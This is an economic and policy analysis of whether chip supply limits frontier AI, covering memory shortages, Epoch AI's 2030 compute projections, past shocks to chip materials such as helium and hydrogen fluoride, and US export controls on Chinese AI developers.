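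Memory makers have the opposite interest. A customer who believes the shortage will last until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract, and SK Hynix gave that forecast while announcing such contracts with 14 customers. Its shares rose almost 11% that day but were still at about half their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity.

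These people may all be right. They know more about their own order books than any outsider, but they would probably say much the same if the shortage were milder. Their spending is better evidence, because they lose money if they're wrong. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and TSMC has around 25 building projects under way. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that TSMC sends its own staff to check on American data centres and their power supplies, and has found no reason to slow down. A chipmaker would be unwise to expand that fast if it expected its products to sit idle for lack of power. But expansion is only a sign of what a company believes, and memory makers have misjudged demand before.

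### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030, assuming developers were willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
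| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the least familiar of these. A model learns in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit, and larger models need more steps. This limits how much useful training developers can fit into a few months, however many chips they have.

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the second. They estimated its power needs from those of Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but its chips would be 4 times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would save another factor of 2, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or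 a little under 6 gigawatts.

Training compute is roughly on course so far. Grok 4's training run in July 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 400-fold increase required threefold growth each year until the end of 2030. If nobody has done a larger run by the end of 2026, the required rate rises to 4.5-fold a year. Developers now publish so little that outsiders can't be sure which rate applies.

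The power estimates look too cautious. The projection was that American AI data centres would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 by 2030. Worldwide AI capacity reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, a share that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, the country had about 15 gigawatts, half the 2030 figure, with five years left. The comparison is loose, because these totals may count overheads differently and another Epoch AI estimate from 2025 put American capacity at only 5 gigawatts. Single sites are growing as expected. The projection allowed for campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Meta plans to open the first 1.7 gigawatts of one in early 2028.

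The researchers correctly identified packaging and HBM as the limits on chip supply at the time. Their central estimate was that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its whole stock would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach 100 million, compared with the fourfold growth of the previous two years. A memory shortage that lasts until 2030 would make this harder, but the researchers' range went as low as 20 million.

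The order of the limits is harder to judge. Since 2024, shortages of chip components have held back the industry more visibly than shortages of power, though the projection ranked power as the tighter limit. But the projection was for 2030, and its ranges for power and chips overlap so much that their ranking was always uncertain. The data and latency limits remain untested, because even the lowest estimate of the data limit is about 120 times the size of Grok 4's run. The projection also set aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, which is now one of the main worries of investors in memory companies.

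## Learning from past interruptions of chip materials

Wars, storms and trade disputes sometimes cut off a country's supply of a chip chemical, which researchers could not do as an experiment. Factory output after such a cutoff is better evidence than anyone's opinion of whether the factories can cope.

An interruption is a good test of how much an industry needs an input only if the cause lies outside that industry. When orders for chips fall, for example, factories buy less helium, but their output is lower because of the missing orders. The analyst also has to know how much supply users lost, which can be far less than the reported loss, and needs a comparison group of similar firms, products or countries that kept their supply to estimate what would have happened without the interruption.

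### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences compares two changes. Suppose Japan's exports of a chemical to South Korea fall from 100 tonnes a month to 20 after Japan restricts them, while its exports to other countries fall from 100 to 80. Exports to Korea would presumably have fallen to 80 without the restriction, so the restriction cut them by three quarters, not four fifths. Researchers usually work in logarithms:

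effect = ln(treated after / treated before) − ln(comparison after / comparison before)

% change = (e^effect − 1) × 100

Here the effect is ln(0.2) − ln(0.8) = −1.39, which converts to −75%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. An event study checks this by repeating the comparison for every month or quarter before and after the event. The estimates should stay close to zero until the event and then jump. If they were already drifting, something other than the event was probably contributing to the difference. The later estimates also show whether the effect fades.

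When no single product or country makes a good comparison, researchers can use a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of several products or countries, with the weights chosen so that it closely tracks the affected series before the event. The gap between the two series after the event is the estimated effect. To judge whether that gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the exercise on products that were not restricted. If many of these placebos show gaps just as large, the original gap is only weak evidence that the restriction had an effect.

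All three methods fail if the event also changes the comparison group. A Japanese exporter that can't sell to Korea may sell more to America, and comparing Korea with America would then exaggerate the loss.

### Japan's controls of 2019

In July 2019, Japan tightened its rules on selling three chemicals to South Korea, for reasons unrelated to demand for chips. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, which coats them for lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used mostly in displays. Japan's official reason was that Korea had been careless about the resale of sensitive goods, but newspapers described the measure as retaliation for Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

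The measure required exporters who had held bulk licences to apply separately for each contract. The government could refuse an application, but it did not ban the exports outright. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of other products to Korea.

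| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | What the controls covered | Effect on Japan's exports to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Strict checks, because it has uses in chemical weapons | −87.9% |
| Photoresist | 88% | Grades for EUV lithography and a few others, under 1% of the quantity | No fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | Some grades only | No fall |

The 87.9% fall is an average from July 2019 to May 2021, calculated from an estimated effect of −2.111 using the formula above. The revised paper, Makioka and Zhang (2024), reports a fall of 96.8% in the first three months. The average fall in kilograms was 97.5%, so the little that still arrived cost nearly five times as much per kilogram, which suggests that it was mostly very pure.

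Makioka and Zhang also compared Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride with a synthetic control, a weighted average made up mainly of Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from China (37.6%) and of other inorganic compounds from Japan (37.8%). This comparison led to the same conclusion.

Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from other countries. Imports rose by an estimated 281.5% from the United States and 144.2% from Taiwan, but from only $0.6 million and $9 million a year, respectively. Applied to the 2018 values, these increases add about $15 million a year, less than a quarter of the roughly $64 million lost from Japan. Some of the American hydrogen fluoride may have originally come from Japan, since Japanese exports to the United States nearly doubled. Chinese supplies, Korean production, stocks or lower use must have closed the rest of the gap.

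Korean production rose, but the evidence comes from chemical makers, not chipmakers. The sales of four Korean chemical companies were 38.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their investment roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. Their sales were already growing before the dispute, and Makioka and Zhang present the figures only as suggestive. The timing of one product, hydrogen fluoride, is more informative. In January 2020 the Korean government announced that a local firm, Soulbrain, could make it in large quantities and pure enough for chips. By September, Samsung had begun using Korean supplies in part of its manufacturing. The replacement thus took 6 to 14 months to appear, with heavy government support and companies that already knew the chemistry.

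It is harder to establish whether Korea made fewer chips in the meantime. The number of chips it exported dipped in the last quarter of 2019, but world demand for memory was falling at the time. Imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by an estimated 98.6% in the third quarter, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that Korean companies may have stopped buying machines they lacked the chemicals to run. Weak demand for memory would also have discouraged them. Dutch machines cost about $17 million each on average, so a few postponed deliveries can greatly change a quarter's total.

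Photoresist was the more worrying dependency, with 88% of imports coming from Japan, but the controls did not test how Korea would cope without that supply. They exempted more than 99% of the quantity and restricted only the small share used for EUV lithography. In December 2019, Japan restored bulk licences for some transactions. The value of Korean imports from Belgium rose about tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which is consistent with buyers switching to EUV photoresist at $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. The press reported that Samsung was buying it from a joint venture between the Belgian research centre imec and JSR, a Japanese company, so Samsung still depended on a Japanese supplier.

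The hydrogen fluoride interruption was a real but partial test of Korea's chip factories. Japan had supplied about a third of Korea's imports, so an 87.9% fall in Japanese shipments removed 28% of the total by value. However, the customs category combines ordinary and very pure grades, and Japan's share of the purest was probably much higher. If so, the factories coped with losing more than 28% of their purest imports, though nobody can calculate the exact share from the customs data.

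### The helium shortage of 2026

At the start of March 2026, Iranian attacks stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, which makes helium as a by-product of natural gas. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships nearly all its helium. The world lost about 30% of its helium supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Qatar says the damage will cut its annual helium exports by 14% for up to five years, so reopening the strait would not restore all of the lost supply.

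Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips, were badly exposed to the 2026 helium shortage because they relied on Qatar. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases there, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

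Nearly all experts agreed that nothing could replace helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* cited a Korean professor of semiconductor devices who saw no viable alternative for cooling wafers. It also warned in March that factories would feel the loss within weeks. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a physicist said neon could do some of the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

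Some published figures were less reliable. Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* quotes a consultant's estimate that making one wafer of 2-nanometre chips takes about 240 litres of liquid helium. That much liquid becomes roughly 180 cubic metres of gas, so the world's annual output of 190 million cubic metres would be enough for only about a million such wafers, with nothing left for hospitals, rockets or older chips. The estimate may count the same helium each time it recirculates through a machine, in which case it is a poor guide to how much a factory has to buy.

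Existing helium stocks covered the first weeks. Helium travels as a very cold liquid that slowly boils off, and most containers begin to lose much of it after 35 to 48 days. A helium consultant estimated that chipmakers stored about six weeks' supply, while the director of a Taiwanese think tank thought TSMC had enough for several months. Some suppliers could also draw on reserves in underground salt caverns. Factory stocks alone could therefore explain normal production in April, but probably not in September.

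During the helium shortage, rationing protected chipmakers at other users' expense. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* describes a letter in which Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect at most half its normal monthly helium, with a surcharge. Analysts expected suppliers to favour chipmakers and hospitals, and to cut supplies for party balloons first. If chip factories normally use a quarter of the world's helium and keep all of it when 30% of the total disappears, everyone else has to manage with 40% less. This fits the pattern Olson described, in which the least important uses absorb the shortage.

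Suppliers also found new routes. American helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, and spot prices tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. By July the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in Wang's (2026) *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers because helium is only a small part of their costs. But other governments kept their own supplies at home, with Russia imposing temporary export controls in April and China stopping exports in July, according to Hsiao's (2026) *China's temporary helium export ban*.

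Recycling could in principle do more than any of these. A factory that recovers 80% of its helium needs to buy only a fifth as much. Several Chinese firms are developing systems that they say can reprocess up to 98%. But the equipment takes time to install, so recycling probably contributed less than stocks and rerouting in the first months.

### What chipmakers produced

Wang (2026) reports in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese chipmakers had avoided broad disruption through the end of July. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

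Some evidence points the other way. In March, an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking equipment, told Reuters that the helium shortage was already affecting production at his company and others (*Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Suppliers may have prioritized large chip factories, leaving less helium for the companies that make the factories' equipment. That kind of shortage would reduce chip output only later, by delaying the opening of new factories.

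The leading chipmakers' revenue rose throughout. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists NT$1,134 billion for the first quarter and NT$1,270 billion for the second. Adding the September figure from UDN's *台積電營收／9月逾5,118億元 創歷年同期新高 優於法人第3季預期* (2026) gives NT$1,494 billion for the third. The third quarter is the most useful because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so many of the wafers TSMC sold in the second quarter had gone into production before helium stocks could run low.

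However, a shortage can raise prices enough that revenue grows even as volume falls. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) includes wafer shipments, which allow a rough check. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, and its revenue per wafer rose about 17% in dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, its dollar revenue was 41.2% higher than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan. If revenue per wafer had again risen by 17%, shipments would have grown by about 21%. For shipments to have fallen by a tenth, revenue per wafer would have had to rise by 57%. TSMC was selling more of its expensive 2-nanometre wafers, so the 21% estimate is too high, but a 57% rise in revenue per wafer is hard to believe.

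Memory data are harder to interpret because prices were rising sharply. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports estimates of each company's DRAM revenue. *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (Hardwareluxx, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties.

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Price | Implied volume |
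|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | +41% on a year earlier | Per wafer, +17% if 2025's rise was repeated | About +21% |
| SK Hynix, DRAM | +43% on the previous quarter | High twenties, in per cent | About +12% |
| Samsung, DRAM | +19% on the previous quarter | Rose, but by less than SK Hynix's | Unclear |

The estimate for SK Hynix is rough. Its total revenue in won rose by 32%, which would imply volume growth nearer 4%, although exchange rates held that figure down. Both calculations suggest that SK Hynix produced more as the shortage went on. Samsung's volume may have risen or fallen. If its prices had risen by 28%, its DRAM shipments would have fallen by 7%, but its prices rose less than SK Hynix's, by an unknown amount. Samsung's contract chipmaking business was certainly busy in the second quarter. AI Central reports that customers had booked all of its 4-nanometre capacity through the following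 year.

These figures rule out a collapse but not a modest loss. Almost every leading chipmaker lost access to Qatari helium at once, so there is no good comparison group, and the AI boom would have raised output anyway. For example, TSMC's wafer shipments might have grown 21% with the shortage but 25% without it. SK hynix (2026) blames the memory shortage on difficult manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build factories, and does not mention helium. This is mild evidence that helium wasn't limiting its output, though a company has reasons not to disclose a weakness in its supplies.

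### Neon in 2022 and quartz in 2024

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, Ingas and Cryoin, stopped production. Neon is used in the lasers of older lithography machines. Prices rose steeply, but the large chipmakers kept working because they had stocks, other suppliers expanded, and many factories had learned to use less neon after a scare in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. South Korea responded by developing its own production and looking for more suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware.

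In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a town in North Carolina whose mines supply most of the world's high-purity quartz. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz. Production resumed within weeks, while crucible makers still had quartz in stock. The hurricane therefore tested how long those stocks would last, but it provided almost no evidence about whether wafer makers could switch to another kind of quartz.

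### Losses that spread from one supplier

Studies of ordinary companies are less reassuring. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) examined hurricanes, floods and other large disasters in the United States over about three decades. Listed American companies have to name any customer that buys more than a tenth of their output, so the researchers could identify customers that were far from a disaster but had a supplier in the affected area. They compared those customers' sales with those of companies whose suppliers were unaffected.

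Sales growth at the affected customers fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, a large drop given how little the average customer spent with any one of these suppliers. The losses occurred mainly when the disrupted supplier made specific inputs, which the researchers identified by signs such as high research spending, many patents or goods with no standard market price. Customers could replace a standard product fairly quickly, but not one that a supplier had developed for a particular use. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a factory that lacks one essential part buys fewer of the others.

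The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 allowed a similar test of a whole economy. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) used a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms bought from which. It compared firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it with firms whose connections to it were more remote. Sales growth was 3.6 percentage points lower for direct customers of firms in the disaster area and 2.9 points lower for their direct suppliers. The losses also reached customers of customers. The paper estimated, using a model of the whole network, that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year, although the four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of national output.

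Helium, neon and German gas are close to being commodities. Helium from any producer will do if it is pure enough, so in a shortage buyers compete for what is left, and chipmakers usually win. Barrot and Sauvagnat's findings apply much better to ASML's lithography machines, Zeiss's mirrors or an approved EUV photoresist, because buyers can't make up a shortage of these by outbidding other industries for the same product. The study's average loss of 2 to 3 points doesn't predict the loss in such cases, since most of the companies studied had other suppliers and most of the disasters were brief.

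### How much a partial loss can prove

The helium shortage shows that chip output need not fall in proportion to the world's supply of an irreplaceable material. Engineers who said helium had no substitute were talking about a step in a factory, and they may well have been right. Chipmakers coped because they kept getting helium, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen to factories without any. Under the constant-elasticity formula, users can get through a moderate loss of a cheap input but still lose most of their output if nearly all of that input disappears.

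Even a hidden loss of chips would have had little effect on frontier AI so far. If the shortage had reduced deliveries of new accelerators by 10% from March to September, developers would have ended September with 6% less training compute than otherwise, since training compute normally grows about 2.6-fold in seven months. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that is a delay of nine days. If deliveries had fallen by 30%, as much as the helium supply, the delay would have been about four weeks. A three-month delay would have required the loss of nearly four fifths of new accelerators throughout the period. The effect of losing 30% of the world's helium for seven months is therefore well below the three-month threshold for necessity, though a near-total loss could still reach it.

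Preparation also helped chipmakers survive past interruptions. They held stocks of neon in 2022 partly because of their experience in 2014, and Korean companies had been diversifying their suppliers since the dispute with Japan. Treating stocks and spare suppliers as unnecessary because the industry survived these episodes would make the next interruption worse. The United States put helium on its 2018 list of critical minerals but later removed it because domestic supply seemed secure, and in 2024 it sold its national helium reserve. The Energy Department designated helium a critical material in October 2026, seven months into the shortage.

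## What restricted access to chips has done to Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the United States has been trying to keep leading AI chips out of China indefinitely, whereas wars and storms have cut off particular chip materials for only a few months at a time. China has skilled AI developers and plenty of electricity, so these export controls are the largest test so far of whether frontier AI progress requires such chips.

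### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American export controls require a licence for each listed product. They also apply to many foreign goods made with American technology, so they restrict TSMC and Samsung as well as Nvidia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the controls to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make its own.

| Date | Main change |
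|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the fastest accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and on equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Controls on the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, and on more equipment |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more equipment, including foreign-made equipment |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks on customers by chip factories and packaging companies |
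| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

Chinese companies used the gaps between export rules to buy chips and memory. They could buy H800s legally for seven or eight months in 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024, but some exporters had until 31 December to comply, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month.

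The January 2026 rule permits sales of chips below limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, with bandwidth capped at 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Forkast. Nvidia's H200 is within the limits, but its newer Blackwell chips are not. The US government takes 25% of the revenue from permitted sales (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*).

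Until November 2026, Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips in other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the rule that now restricts this. Suppliers need a licence to send leading accelerators to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain licences. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

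### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's compute. These figures imply that China had about 2 million H100e in total, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

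ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's compute. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects rented chips to provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026.

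The chip controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American rivals, but far more than the rules suggest. Because China has never had to do without leading chips altogether, the controls have tested only the effects of scarcity.

### What limits Huawei's production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year comes to 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

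Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR is an example of a chip redesigned to do without HBM. It has the same processor as the 950DT but only 40% of the memory bandwidth. That is enough for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte of data, but it seriously slows down generating the answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

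Huawei also lacks modern lithography. ASML has never been able to sell its EUV machines to China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip factory, uses older ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC and its packagers take about eight months to turn a wafer into finished accelerators, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC.

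SMIC's yields are poor too, which probably explains why Huawei reduced each processor die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With D at 0.2, for illustration, the smaller die would raise the yield from 26% to 45%.

Even so, SMIC probably had processors to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month, while Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000. Extra memory would therefore raise Huawei's output more than extra processors would.

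This may change by 2028. Epoch AI explains the difference in output between Nvidia and a Huawei that used only Chinese HBM by multiplying two ratios:

difference in compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

By this calculation, Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9). The first factor falls because Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and the second rises because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China can supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

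Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The HBM control should therefore affect Chinese models more from 2027 than it has so far.

### Which chips trained the best Chinese models

Huawei's output matters less to the test if Chinese developers train their best models on other chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in November 2026 by the research group Unemployment Labs, describes a way to check whether they do. A model starts as a set of random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original values. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced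 those traces.

Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H800. The method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

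A match identifies only the chip that generated the initial numbers. The developer could then have trained the model on other chips, though it would have little reason to. The match also can't show where the chip was, so the developer may have rented it legally.

The newest models with readable fingerprints from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Developers can thus get fairly close to the frontier without the latest generation of chips, but TSMC made the Hopper processors too. Training a large model without Nvidia is possible but difficult. The best example of success is LongCat-2.0, which has no Nvidia fingerprint and which its developer, Meituan, says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers in the room, and went back to Nvidia.

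### The gap in months

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first reached the score of a new Chinese one, but scores rarely match exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing the Chinese model with the next better American one makes the gap too short, while using the next worse one makes it too long. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's capability index in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o4-mini 144.9 in April, so the gap was between seven and a half and just over eight months. Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores avoids having to choose between the two American models.

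The choice of tests makes a bigger difference to the measured gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released only two months earlier. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

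CAISI gave V4 an overall score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close most of the gap with American models in July 2026, when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) quotes Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the testing site Arena, who thought Chinese models might be only two or three months behind. By September, K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

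K3 was also much weaker at hacking than the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two government institutes asked it to write programs that exploited 41 known flaws in web-browser code. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

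| Chinese models | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Epoch AI's index | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 2026 | UK AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
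| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Stoica's judgement | 2 to 3 |
| GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI hacking tests put open models 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the source of the comparison for GLM-5.3, reports that the gap may now be as long as nine months. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though part of that difference comes from a recent change in how the index works.

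Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, with no steady trend. The gap shrinks whenever a strong Chinese model is released and then grows until the next one, so an estimate made on release day will be smaller than one made two months later.

### Two readings of the same gap

A difference of a few per cent on a test that good models nearly max out can mean that one model is many months behind another. Some analysts nevertheless conclude from the small gap between Chinese and American models that leading chips are replaceable. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found in autumn 2026 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed the best American model by only 3% on LiveBench, a set of tests. He argues that Chinese companies are finding ways around the limits on their hardware, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index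 finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's annual survey, although private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States.

Others regard the persistent gap as evidence that the chips are necessary. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese developers also say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had lost access to accelerators. A company competing for investors is unlikely to invent a shortage, although blaming chips is more comfortable than blaming its own researchers.

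The Chinese developers who came closest to the frontier seem to have used leading chips that were stockpiled, smuggled or rented, which weakens the claim that these chips are replaceable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggled chips may explain the difference.

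Chinese developers might well have been behind even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, because they also have less money and talent. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

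The controls probably made some of these disadvantages worse. Qian says researchers are reluctant to join Chinese laboratories partly because the lack of compute leaves them less free to try out ideas. Investors also have less reason to fund a company that can't buy the hardware it needs. Comparing only companies with equal staff and funding would therefore miss this part of the damage.

The gap before the controls can't be used to measure their effect either, because developers in the two countries were never building models like those behind ChatGPT with equal access to chips. The first rule came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and for another year Chinese companies could buy chips nearly as good as the forbidden ones.

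According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of its index for much more than three months, and every model that took the lead was American. Chinese developers have taken seven months on average just to draw level. This rough comparison suggests that all their disadvantages together delay them by at least four months, and the chip controls are responsible for an unknown part of that delay.

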